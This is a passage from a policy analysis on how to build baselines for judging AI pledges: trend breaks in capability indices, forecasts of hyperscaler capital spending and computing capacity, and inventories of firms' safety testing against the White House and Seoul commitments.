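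Suppose an index that had been rising by 6 points a year starts rising by 14. Developers release a frontier model every three months, starting on the day of the break, and their scores scatter around the line by about 3 points. For simplicity, assume that the analyst knows the old slope exactly and allows for a jump.

| Months since the break | Models released since | Standard error of the new slope, points a year | Change of 8 points, in standard errors |
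|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 7 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 9 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

Growth has more than doubled, but after six months the data are still quite consistent with no change. A statistical test detects the break after about a year if its date is known, and after closer to 18 months if it isn't. Noisier scores or fewer releases would delay detection in either case.

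Epoch AI used a different check, which suits baselines well because it imitates forecasting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, measured each curve's error in predicting the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that follows every past fluctuation usually does badly on this test.

The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support an account with a single jump at the Mythos model and no change in pace, but that adding unreleased models makes this account untenable. In a LessWrong comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. The distinction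 between a jump and a change in slope matters for a baseline because a jump of 5 points is still 5 points three years later, whereas the effect of a change in slope keeps growing.

A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An analyst who sees a break in a national total should check whether any individual firm's growth rate changed before looking for a cause.

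### Forecasters and prediction markets

Experts can consider things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a new training method that has not yet affected any published score. But they have forecast AI progress poorly, mostly by underestimating it. In 2021 a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind paid people to predict how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted a score of about 13 per cent, but the actual score was 50 per cent, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting*. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a 9 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 2 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

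The acceleration at Anthropic also surprised specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That was too low if METR's central estimate is right, but still better than a straight-line projection, which assumes no speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration due to AI "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given even odds that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Five days after METR published, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027.

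That speed is useful, since a statistical test would have needed several more models, but it also makes expert opinion an unstable baseline. An analyst who uses expert opinion should record the forecasts and the forecasters' reasons on the freeze date, rather than try to reconstruct them later.

Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, have an extra problem when the subject is a pledge, because their prices already reflect the chance that the pledge will work. Suppose traders think that developers would release 40 untested models without a pledge and 30 with one, and consider the pledge as likely as not. The market's forecast will be 35. If the government makes the pledge and developers release 30, an analyst using the market's forecast as the baseline will find an effect of 5 instead of 10. Organisers should therefore ask what will happen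 *if there is no pledge*. They can cancel the bets if the pledge goes ahead, but people may not put much effort into a bet they expect to be cancelled.

Most baselines should use the recent trend as their central projection. Forecasters are more useful for identifying what could break the trend and estimating how likely a break is.

### What a break does to a pledge

When growth slows, a government can meet its pledge without effort because the business-as-usual baseline has fallen below the pledged limit. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a country had promised that the computing power it installed each quarter would grow no more than tenfold in two years. The promise would have looked demanding, because the 2023 trend implied 36-fold growth. If the country's purchases had then followed world sales, they would have grown about sixfold, and the government would have kept its promise without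 refusing any permits. An analyst who still used the old trend would credit the government with preventing five-sixths of the quarterly installations projected for the end of the two years.

An institute can fail to keep a sincere pledge because the trend speeds up. Suppose it promises to test every frontier model on tasks as long as the model can manage, and plans for task lengths to double every seven months. Under that plan, it would lengthen its tests about 3.3-fold in a year. If the doubling time turned out to be four months, it would need to lengthen them 8-fold. The institute would then break its promise even if it carried out its plan in full, though the pledge might have led it to more than triple the length of its tests.

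Fixed thresholds also become outdated sooner when progress speeds up. Suppose a rule covers models that score at least 14 points above today's best. If the top score rises 6 points a year, the rule would not apply to any model for more than two years, but if it rises 14 points a year, the first model would qualify after one year. Soon afterwards every frontier model would exceed the threshold, and the rule would no longer single out unusually capable ones.

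The sign of an effect can even depend on whether the baseline starts before or after a break. In September 2026, during METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to slow improvements in its models' capabilities (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Suppose Anthropic turned this into a pledge. Dprkay's reading of METR's chart puts the rise in Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, and implies a rise of about 15 a year before the acceleration. If the rate then fell to 22, the company would have slowed by 7 points a year compared with the new trend, but sped up by 7 compared with the old one. For a pledge made in late 2026, the new trend is the right baseline, provided that the acceleration is real and would have continued without the pledge.

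### Several scenarios instead of one line

The first remedy is to publish several baselines before the pledge takes effect. *METR Time Horizons* did this for task length, with one line that doubles every seven months, one that doubles every 3.5 months, and one that returns to the seven-month rate by the end of 2026. Each baseline for a pledge should have a stated cause and a rough probability.

Suppose a country promises to slow the growth of its computing power, and after two years its quarterly installations have grown 5-fold. Scenarios in which installations multiply by 2.5, 4 or 6 each year give baselines of about 6, 16 and 36 times the starting level. Installations were below all three baselines, which is some evidence that the pledge had an effect, but the reduction could be anywhere from about 1 to 31 times the starting level. If installations had grown 10-fold, even the direction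 of the effect would depend on the scenario. The analyst could then look for evidence of which scenario came true, for example in countries that had made no pledge.

### Pledges indexed to the frontier

A pledge can also refer to the frontier instead of a fixed score. "We will test the five most capable models released each year" means much the same whether progress speeds up or slows down, unlike "we will test every model that scores above 160."

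Indexing works better for supplying tests than for restraining development. If the leading developer promises to stay within 10 points of the best model, the promise doesn't constrain it, because the best model is its own. Indexing also requires measuring the frontier, and measurements based on public models will be too low when companies keep stronger models private.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how much an indexed threshold depends on the baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that one of the policy's thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis, so the same data can put Anthropic above or below the threshold. Cotra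 thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

Noticing a break can take time, even inside the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Letting expectations trigger a threshold may give earlier warning, but will make the threshold harder for outsiders to check.

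### Revision rules fixed in advance

A rule for revising a baseline should name the data series, the review dates, the statistical test and who applies it. A workable rule for a five-year pledge might have a university review the trend every January. The university would change the slope only if at least seven models had appeared since the suspected break, the change in slope exceeded three standard errors, and dated evidence pointed to a cause other than the pledge. The new slope would apply from the date of the break, and the university would publish the results under both the old and new baselines.

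The cause of a trend break matters because a pledge that slows chip purchases will itself produce one, and lowering the baseline to match would erase the pledge's measured effect. The analyst should check whether the same break appears in countries or companies the pledge does not cover. For chip sales, companies' revised spending plans may also show a slowdown before the sales figures do.

The obvious objection to revising the baseline is that a government about to miss a target could claim that circumstances have changed and give itself an easier one. A complicated revision rule makes that claim easier to defend. The concern is reasonable because governments already choose flattering baselines when they can, as Türkiye's emissions forecast showed.

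But refusing to revise the baseline can favor the government just as much. In the example of the country whose computing power grew sixfold, the fixed baseline credits the government with a slowdown it did nothing to cause. It is better to let the baseline change and keep the target as it was. A revision then changes the estimated effect but not whether the government met its target. The analyst must make revisions that hurt the government as well as those that help it.

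Revising the baseline after a break in the trend helps little with short pledges. If a break takes 12 to 18 months to confirm, at least half of a two-year pledge will have passed before the analyst can revise the baseline. Until then, the analyst will have to rely on scenarios written at the start.

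## Forecasting private AI investment from company plans

An analyst can forecast private investment rather than only write scenarios and wait, because companies disclose much of what they plan to spend. The quantity to forecast is capital expenditure (capex), company spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Governments often include this spending in their own announcements.

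### What each kind of evidence is worth

Announcing a data centre costs almost nothing, so a press release is weak evidence that anyone will build it. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus, Data City, and said the first 300 megawatts would open in 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found no further news of it and no sign of building work in satellite images. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on construction, so it has a reason to criticise free estimates. But other counts also show a large gap between announcements and building. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* lists 387 projects announced in 2024, and 149 announced in 2023, that had not started construction.

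Guidance, a listed company's own public forecast of its spending or results, is better evidence because executives have to explain to investors every quarter why they raised or lowered it. But guidance usually gives one worldwide total and seldom extends far into the future. In October 2026, for example, Amazon said only that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

Signed contracts extend further into the future. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. It also had $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. These sums cover energy and inventory as well as data centres, and don't show how much falls in any one year.

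The analyst has to separate applications for permits and grid connections from approvals. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, nearly five times the state's record peak. Such requests are little better as evidence than a press release, while approvals are much stronger. A missing approval can outweigh company guidance. Oracle told investors in June that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Federal regulators had already opened a full review of the gas pipeline that the campus needs, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

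Construction under way is the strongest evidence, partly because outsiders can see it. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date land clearing, finished roofs and cooling equipment. It assumes a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. Dates slip even at this stage. The cloud company Nebius and its builder planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but SemiAnalysis estimates they had about 25 in mid-December.

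How often projects slip depends on which ones the analyst counts. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reported a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 projects planned for 2026 would run into trouble. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, changed its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by only about 1 per cent in six months. It argues that Sightline's list is weighted towards speculative projects that were never going to open that year. Few projects were cancelled, even on Sightline's list. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, but Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects in all. A baseline should therefore move most troubled projects to a later year instead of deleting them.

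### How much is fixed when a government makes its pledge

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which limits what a new pledge can change in the near term. If a government makes a pledge in December 2026 and a company breaks ground the next month because of it, the site will typically reach a gigawatt in early 2029. Companies will have started most of the gigawatt sites running before then without the pledge, so those sites belong in the baseline. A government that promises new capacity by 2028 is largely promising that companies will finish projects they have already started.

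There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives build times of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it tracked, so a very fast builder could start after the pledge and still finish in time. A government can also unblock a stalled project. If federal regulators approved the New Mexico pipeline early because of a pledge, the pledge's effect would be the months saved, not the whole campus.

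A half-finished data centre is good evidence of where a company will expand and roughly when, but weaker evidence of how much it will spend there. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Similarly, about 65 per cent of Google's technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment. Companies install the chips late in construction, and until then they can buy fewer of them or send them to another country.

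### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

In December 2025, Wall Street analysts' combined forecast was that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The article does not name the companies, but a Miami Herald report on a later Goldman note lists Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The forecast rose to $667 billion by late February (Cingari, *AI Overdrive*, 2026), $755 billion in May and $794 billion in August.

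In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, Epoch AI projected capex of $770 billion for 2026 by extending the trend at the same five companies. Their capex had grown about 70 per cent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Fitzgerald added up guidance from four companies, leaving out Oracle. His January total includes his own estimate for Microsoft.

| Forecast for 2026 | Companies | Capex | Growth on 2025 |
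|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, December 2025 | Probably five | $527 billion | About 28% |
| Guidance, January 2026 | Four, without Oracle | Over $640 billion | About 54% |
| Consensus, February 2026 | Probably five | $667 billion | 62% |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation, February 2026 | Five | $770 billion | About 70% |
| Guidance, October 2026 | Four, without Oracle | $720–740 billion | 73–78% |

The dollar figures need adjusting because some cover four companies and others cover five. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) put the early plans of all five at $660 billion to $690 billion. Comparing that range with the January guidance from four of them suggests that Oracle adds roughly $20 billion to $50 billion. Adding Oracle brings the October guidance to roughly $740 billion to $790 billion, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure and is more than $200 billion above the December consensus.

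Some totals also include finance leases, long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, while others leave them out. Growth rates are safer to compare, as long as each uses the same definition in both years. The guidance rows show growth from the $416 billion that the four companies spent in 2025, as reported in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The December consensus is measured against the 2025 total implied by the February consensus.

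The extrapolation did well, but comparing its $770 billion with the analysts' $527 billion overstates its advantage. Epoch AI made its projection in February, after companies had published their plans for the year, and by the end of that month the analysts' consensus already implied growth of 62 per cent. The year is also unfinished. The four companies had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, and to meet their guidance they need to spend about $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, compared with $210 billion in the third.

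Analysts' forecasts have been too low more than once. Goldman Sachs found that the consensus forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20 per cent, but actual growth exceeded 50 per cent each time.

Errors of this size are serious for a baseline because conservative forecasts would have made ordinary spending in these years look like a policy success. If the American government had promised in December 2025 to increase AI investment and then done nothing, an analyst who applied the consensus growth rate to the four companies would have had a baseline of about $530 billion. The middle of the companies' October guidance is $730 billion, so the analyst would have credited the empty promise with $200 billion. The false effect would have been about $90 billion with a baseline from the January guidance, and a little over $20 billion with one that assumed growth of 70 per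 cent.

Guidance was too low as well, though by less. Between January and October, Amazon, Google and Meta each raised the midpoint of their guidance by 10 to 12 per cent. An analyst might add 10 per cent to next January's figures, but a single year is weak evidence for such a rule. The analyst would also need to check why companies revised their guidance. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, a reason unrelated to policy. If a company raised its guidance because of a tax break promised in the pledge, that increase would be part of the pledge's effect.

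### Why the next error could go the other way

Capex cannot keep growing faster than the cash that pays for it unless outside funding covers the difference. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the five companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Capex was growing 70 per cent a year and cash flow 23 per cent, and on those trends capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the crossover by about a quarter either way. Epoch AI calls these simple extrapolations, and they do not allow for the extra cash that the new data centres may earn.

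The third-quarter results were close to that projection, though Google and Meta were well ahead of it. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, was negative at both companies and at Amazon. Epoch AI's trends had implied that it would turn negative in early 2027 at Google and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. One quarter may not be representative, and Google's figure of minus $9.1 billion also reflected a European fine and the cost of inventory for chip systems it was selling. Combined free cash flow at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft over the past twelve months was still positive, at $62 billion, but it had fallen 70 per cent in a year.

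None of this forces companies to stop building. They remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. But their plans now depend more on investors, who became less forgiving in the autumn. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent on 29 October, the worst day in the company's history. Slower growth in its search business was part of the reason. Oracle's shares had fallen 34 per cent that year by 12 November, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026).

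Demand shows no sign of slowing yet. Thoelcke quotes the head of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, saying that the company is "largely sold out through 2027", and Oracle has been renewing expiring contracts at 20 per cent higher prices. Companies may be unable to spend as much as they want, either because investors refuse to fund them or because they lack data centres with enough power to run the chips.

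Physical limits already slow some projects. Hiar lists power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment, and Thoelcke reports that the head of Vertiv, a supplier to data centres, also names permitting and skilled labour. Electricity is a tighter limit in smaller countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average American power generation, but about 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's.

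Forecasts for 2027 differ widely. Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that the bank UBS expects capex growth to slow to 25 per cent in 2027 and 6 per cent in 2028. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. If spending starts from $730 billion, it would reach about $910 billion at UBS's rate and $1,240 billion with another year of 70 per cent growth. If an analyst assumed 70 per cent growth and UBS turned out to be right, a government that had promised to restrain AI investment would get credit for a $330 billion cut that was due to investors and power companies.

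The trillion-dollar figure is a reasonable central estimate for a baseline written now, with the other two as low and high scenarios. The companies could pay for most of their earlier growth out of their own cash but may not be able to do so for future growth, so three years of forecasts that were too low are not enough reason to choose the highest one.

### Converting dollars into computing capacity

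Many AI pledges concern computing capacity, whereas companies report dollars. The conversion takes three steps:

new capacity = S × h × c × p

Here S is total spending, h is the share spent on computing hardware, c is the share of the hardware budget spent on AI chips, and p is the capacity bought per dollar of chips.

Of $10 billion spent on data centres, about $4.8 billion would go to chips. This estimate uses Epoch AI's cost figures, which put h at 30/44, or 68 per cent. It also assumes that c is 70 per cent, which is plausible because servers also need memory, ordinary processors and networking. An Nvidia H100 cost around $26,000 in 2025, but Epoch AI's sales data imply that the average dollar spent on AI chips late that year bought 2.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s. One H100-equivalent therefore cost about $11,200, and the $10 billion would have bought about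 430,000 of them.

The calculation above gives about $23,000 per H100 equivalent. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Microsoft's Fairwater site would cost upwards of $100 billion and hold the equivalent of 5 million H100s, which works out to at least $20,000 each, including buildings.

Chips bought later will provide more computing power per dollar. If this continues to improve at the trend of 49 per cent a year, $10 billion in constant 2025 dollars would buy about 950,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the trend, 36 to 66 per cent a year, gives a range of roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million. A government that promised to double its country's annual installations of computing power could therefore keep the promise in two years without any rise in spending.

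The computing power a dollar buys also depends on the buyer. Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make, so a dollar it spends on one of its recent chips buys about 2.5 times as much computing power, on paper, as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Two countries could each attract $10 billion and end up with very different capacity. The figures are also for chips sold, which may sit unused for months until a building is ready.

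### Which country the spending belongs to

Company totals are worldwide, but a national baseline needs only the part invested in one country. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates about $1 trillion of investment worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Goldman started from the $794 billion consensus and subtracted the companies' 2022 capex, on the view that nearly all the growth since then has gone into AI. It then added private and foreign companies and divided the total according to where firms had announced projects. Treating the $794 billion as American AI investment would overstate it by more than $200 billion.

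The weakness of Goldman's estimate is that it uses announcements to determine where spending occurs. Goldman checked the result against government statistics and trade data, which also gave just under $600 billion for the United States. Customs records offer another check because they show where chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them to put the American share at 72 per cent. This is higher than Goldman's 58 per cent of spending, but it covers chips over several years, while Goldman's figure covers all AI investment in one year.

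Joint ventures can lead analysts to miss spending or count it twice. Meta owns a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. An analyst who looks only at Meta's own investment could miss about $33 billion of American construction. An analyst who counts the partners' construction costs and later adds Meta's leases as new investment would count the same buildings twice.

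For a smaller country, starting with individual sites and using company totals only to fill the gaps works best. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion next year, and permits and construction records account for $60 billion of it, including $6 billion in the country under study. If none of the remaining $40 billion goes there, the baseline is $6 billion. If the country gets 10% of the remainder, the same share as at the known sites, the baseline is $10 billion. The analyst can publish that range before the pledge takes effect and later use customs data to check whether the chips arrived.

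## Recording the safety testing that firms already do

Listed companies have to tell investors what they spend, but much of their work on model safety is never made public. A baseline for a pledge on safety testing therefore starts with a dated list of the testing each firm was doing before anyone signed.

### What goes into the inventory

Six practices cover most of what firms have promised. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In external red-teaming, people from outside the company attack the model. Government access before release lets an AI safety institute run its own tests. Firms also protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The other two practices are reporting incidents and publishing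 a safety framework.

For each firm and each practice, the analyst records whether the firm was doing it on the freeze date, when it started, how thoroughly it did it, and what evidence shows this. Thoroughness is the easiest to neglect. One firm might give three outsiders two days with an early version of its model, while another gives fifty experts several months. An inventory that recorded only "yes" or "no" would treat both firms the same, and would show no change if the first firm began testing as carefully as the second because of a pledge. The number of testers, the hours they worked and the model version they tested are better measures.

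A sentence in a press release is weak evidence that a firm tested a model, a detailed technical document is better, and confirmation by an outsider who saw the work is best. The baseline should record "no evidence found" separately from "not done".

Whether a practice belongs in the baseline depends on when it began, which may be well before the firm wrote about it. On 26 July 2023, five days after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic described more than 150 hours of testing that it had done with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. This testing belongs in the baseline because it began before the pledge, even though Anthropic described it afterwards.

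### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight promises. The companies would:

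1. red-team their models, both internally and with outsiders;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
7. research risks to society;
8. use AI on society's greatest problems.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, which excluded OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company well behind the frontier could have signed it without having to test any of its models. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's best model.

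Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect whether they release a model. A firm could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to red-team.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on this point. Sixteen companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks, so a firm could comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

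### An inventory for OpenAI

The table shows the inventory for OpenAI as of the day before each set of commitments. Much of the evidence comes from the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI published in March 2023 and which covers the model's risks and tests.

| Practice | 20 July 2023 | 20 May 2024 | How thoroughly, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, since GPT-4 at the latest | Yes | Covered weapons, cyber-attacks and self-copying, partly on early versions of the model (system card) |
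| External red-teaming | Yes, since GPT-4 at the latest | Yes, with a standing network since September 2023 | More than 50 outside experts for GPT-4 (system card) |
| Government access before release | Promised to Britain in June 2023, no test found | No test found | Government and company statements only |
| Security of model weights | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI published a fuller account in June 2024, after Seoul |
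| Incident reporting | One case found | No regular system found | Public account of a data leak in March 2023 |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes, since December 2023 | Sets risk levels for several dangerous capabilities (the framework itself) |

OpenAI was already largely doing what it promised the White House on red-teaming and on publishing its models' capabilities. It was also partly doing what it promised on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. It had run a reward scheme since April 2023, but the scheme covered ordinary security bugs and not dangerous behaviour by the models.

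Other firms also had their models tested. The group that later became METR had tested both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by March 2023. Meta released its Llama 2 model three days before the White House announcement and reported that over 350 people had helped red-team it.

The promise to share information is harder to classify. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body for this purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Five days is too short to set up such a body, so the companies must have been planning it while they negotiated the commitments. The Forum could be an early effect of the pledge, or a separate project that the companies wrote into it.

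The main promise at Seoul, to have a safety framework, was new for most of the sixteen signatories, but three already had one. Anthropic had released its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the company's Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments.

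Even this count depends on the freeze date and the definition of a framework. A freeze date in April 2024 would exclude Google DeepMind, whose timing suggests that it had the summit in mind. A looser definition would add Inflection, which had published a frontier safety policy in 2023. Determining whether the Seoul commitments caused the other firms to publish their frameworks requires evidence from after the summit.

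### Scoring sixteen firms against their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most complete check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "does the company include AI systems in its bug bounty programme?", and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A firm earned a point only if its own public documents provided enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

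The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, level with Anthropic and Microsoft in the detailed results, and Apple scored lowest at 13 per cent. The results varied even more between promises:

| Promise or indicator | Result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Firms that make neither got the points automatically; the seven that do averaged 84% |
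| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight firms scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven firms scored zero and none scored more than 67% |
| Sharing information with government (one indicator) | 2 of 16 firms | Only OpenAI and Anthropic, through agreements with the American AI safety institute |
| Reporting capabilities (one indicator) | 16 of 16 firms | Companies want customers to know what their models can do |

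These scores measure compliance and disclosure, not whether the pledge changed what firms did. All sixteen firms got the point for reporting capabilities, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, so nearly all of them would probably have done so without the pledge. OpenAI got both points for rewarding outsiders, although it had opened its scheme three months before it signed. The automated part of the search covered anything firms had done since the beginning of 2023, so it included more than six months of practice from before the pledge.

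The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 42.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better. If they are right, the gap existed before anyone signed and is not evidence that the commitments worked better on early signatories.

Scoring the same 30 indicators using only evidence about practice up to 20 July 2023 would have helped to settle this. If OpenAI had earned 17 points then, its 25 points at the end of 2024 would be a rise of 8, and the analyst could ask how many of those 8 it would have gained anyway. If it had already earned 24, the analyst would have a rise of only 1 point to explain.

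Some scores might have fallen. OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting limitations, which Wang and colleagues judged on each firm's leading model at the end of 2024. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had a section on limitations and would probably have earned the point.

A score from before the pledge would have its own bias. Firms published less about safety in early 2023, so some of any later rise would come from firms writing down what they already did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after a pledge on what they did to keep it, partly to clarify whether they changed course. A report of what firms were already doing when they signed would be just as useful, and much harder to reconstruct later.

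### Safety frameworks at the end of 2025

An inventory for a pledge made now needs a more recent starting point. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models, accountability, plans for updating the policy | 12 |
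| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when to test, conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

A new pledge to "adopt safeguards for released models" would therefore add nothing to these twelve documents, while a pledge to draw out a model's full abilities could add something to five of them. This fairly technical promise affects how much every other test is worth, because a careless test can miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find.

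The table counts what firms have written, but an inventory has to record what they do. The table also treats quite different documents alike. For instance, it counts both Cohere and Anthropic as having deployment safeguards, but Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while Anthropic's concentrates on weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that does AI research.

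### When practice weakens

Anthropic changed one of the policies in METR's comparison within three months. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

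Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that making the policy depend on other companies was a massive change, because Anthropic had presented the old one as unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

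The new policy did not weaken every practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on regular risk reports and on external review of them. METR's review of one such report found that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration, and an inventory badly needs outside evidence of this kind. Each practice should have its own entry, because a single score for the whole framework would hide that one practice had weakened while another improved.

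Other firms' policies also allow for weaker safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of severe harm. But the 2025 version allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

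Clauses like OpenAI's make each firm's baseline depend on what the others do. If one developer cuts its testing, others may follow, and a forecast that treats each firm separately will miss this. The clauses also increase the effect a joint pledge could have, because a promise that binds all the leading firms might hold each of them to a standard that none would keep alone. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

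A pledge to maintain existing practice can therefore have an additional effect. Suppose eight firms use outside red-teamers today and promise to continue for two years, and three of them would have stopped without the promise. If all eight still use outsiders after two years, a before-and-after comparison shows no change, even though the promise kept outside testing going at three firms.

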